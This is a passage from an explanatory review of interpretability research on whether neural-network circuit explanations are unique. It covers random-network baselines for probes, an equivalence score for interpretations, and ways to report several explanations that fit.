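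*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes a study with the opposite result, in which varying seven defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed the inputs, while this study changed the methods for finding and evaluating a circuit.

The level of detail matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are consistent, but those for unrelated tasks share most of their components. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but not consistent.

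A model's confidence may also affect how many alternatives there are. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* with "Simba" as the intermediate answer and "Scar" as the final one. Yavuz then copied in the values that 12 selected neurons had when the model was given only the first step, which could make the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

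### Explanations of random networks

A method can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues tested probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

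Their remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomised networks)

A small p means the trained network's score would be unusual for a random one. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. When the probes had to identify parts of speech instead, only those on BERT's middle layers passed.

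The information can be present even when the test fails. A word's input embedding already contains much of the information about its part of speech, and that information survives random layers. The comparison with random layers measures what training added, which is the evidence required to support a claim about learned mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would also report how much the result varies with the data, the random seed and their choices in the analysis.

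Comparison with random networks gives no way to choose between two explanations that both pass. In the paper's example, two neurons, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Either neuron produces the right output when the other is switched off. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two neurons are interchangeable.

If the input is 0 and we force A to 1, the system outputs 1, but an account that contains only B predicts 0, so this test rules it out. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the account that contains only A. Only the circuit with both neurons passes every test. We already know which interventions to try in this example, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that finding them in a large network is an open problem.

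### When two interpretations are equivalent

To count competing explanations, one needs a rule for when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they use an approximate test that doesn't require anyone to write down either interpretation:

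1. Take two networks and make variants of each by changing parts that don't matter for the task.
2. Check whether the first network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network.
3. Do the same for the second network, and repeat with new variants.

If the networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

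Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score among the sorting algorithms was 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects broad similarities between algorithms.

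On the task with John and Mary, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the score is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a much larger one.

Sun and Toneva first made variants of the language models by altering components that earlier studies had left out of the circuit. But Chen and colleagues found accurate circuits with very little in common, so a component outside one circuit may belong to another. The score could therefore depend on which circuit the researchers start from.

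### One explanation, several, or only the common part

One response is to tighten the standards until only one explanation is left. This is easy for path-based sums, because people can agree on an output, a straight line between steps and a rule for weight decay. But these conventions don't make the numbers describe the finished function. In the wx example, 4.04 and 40.04 are each the only correct contribution for their own training run.

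Uniqueness matters more for circuits, because someone who believes that a network carries out one particular algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. Simplicity alone didn't rule them out in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Testing with more varied interventions is a better approach, because if an explanation passes them all, adding tests can only reduce the number of its rivals.

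Another response is to accept several explanations as correct. This works well for the sums, because they measure different things. The path-based figure of 4.04 is the total push from (1, 1) during training. The Shapley value of 0.60 is the average change in the prediction from adding that point to the training set. The two figures conflict only if someone presents both as the point's share of the prediction without saying what "share" means.

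It works less well for the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the standards the same. They mention that physicists accept a similar situation, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics start from different quantities and make the same predictions. A pragmatist could likewise accept any circuit that helps people predict and control the network. But circuits that give the same outputs on ordinary inputs can imply different ways to control the network. In the system with two copying neurons, someone relying on the account that contains only A would switch off A to stop the behaviour, but B would keep it going.

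Reporting only what all the explanations have in common can leave nothing useful. The accounts "A", "B" and "A and B" share no neuron, so their common circuit is empty and always outputs 0. The sums in the table have little in common except that (1, 1) raises the prediction and (2, 0) doesn't. Makou and colleagues instead keep the connections that most searches select, which worked well in their models. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this would work less well if the searches deliberately looked for alternatives.

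Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. For the two neurons, the report would say that either is enough, so an engineer would know to switch off both. For the wx model, it would give the contribution of (1, 1) as 0.04 plus 0.4 per unit of training time, so a reader could see how much of the 40.04 comes from the length of training.
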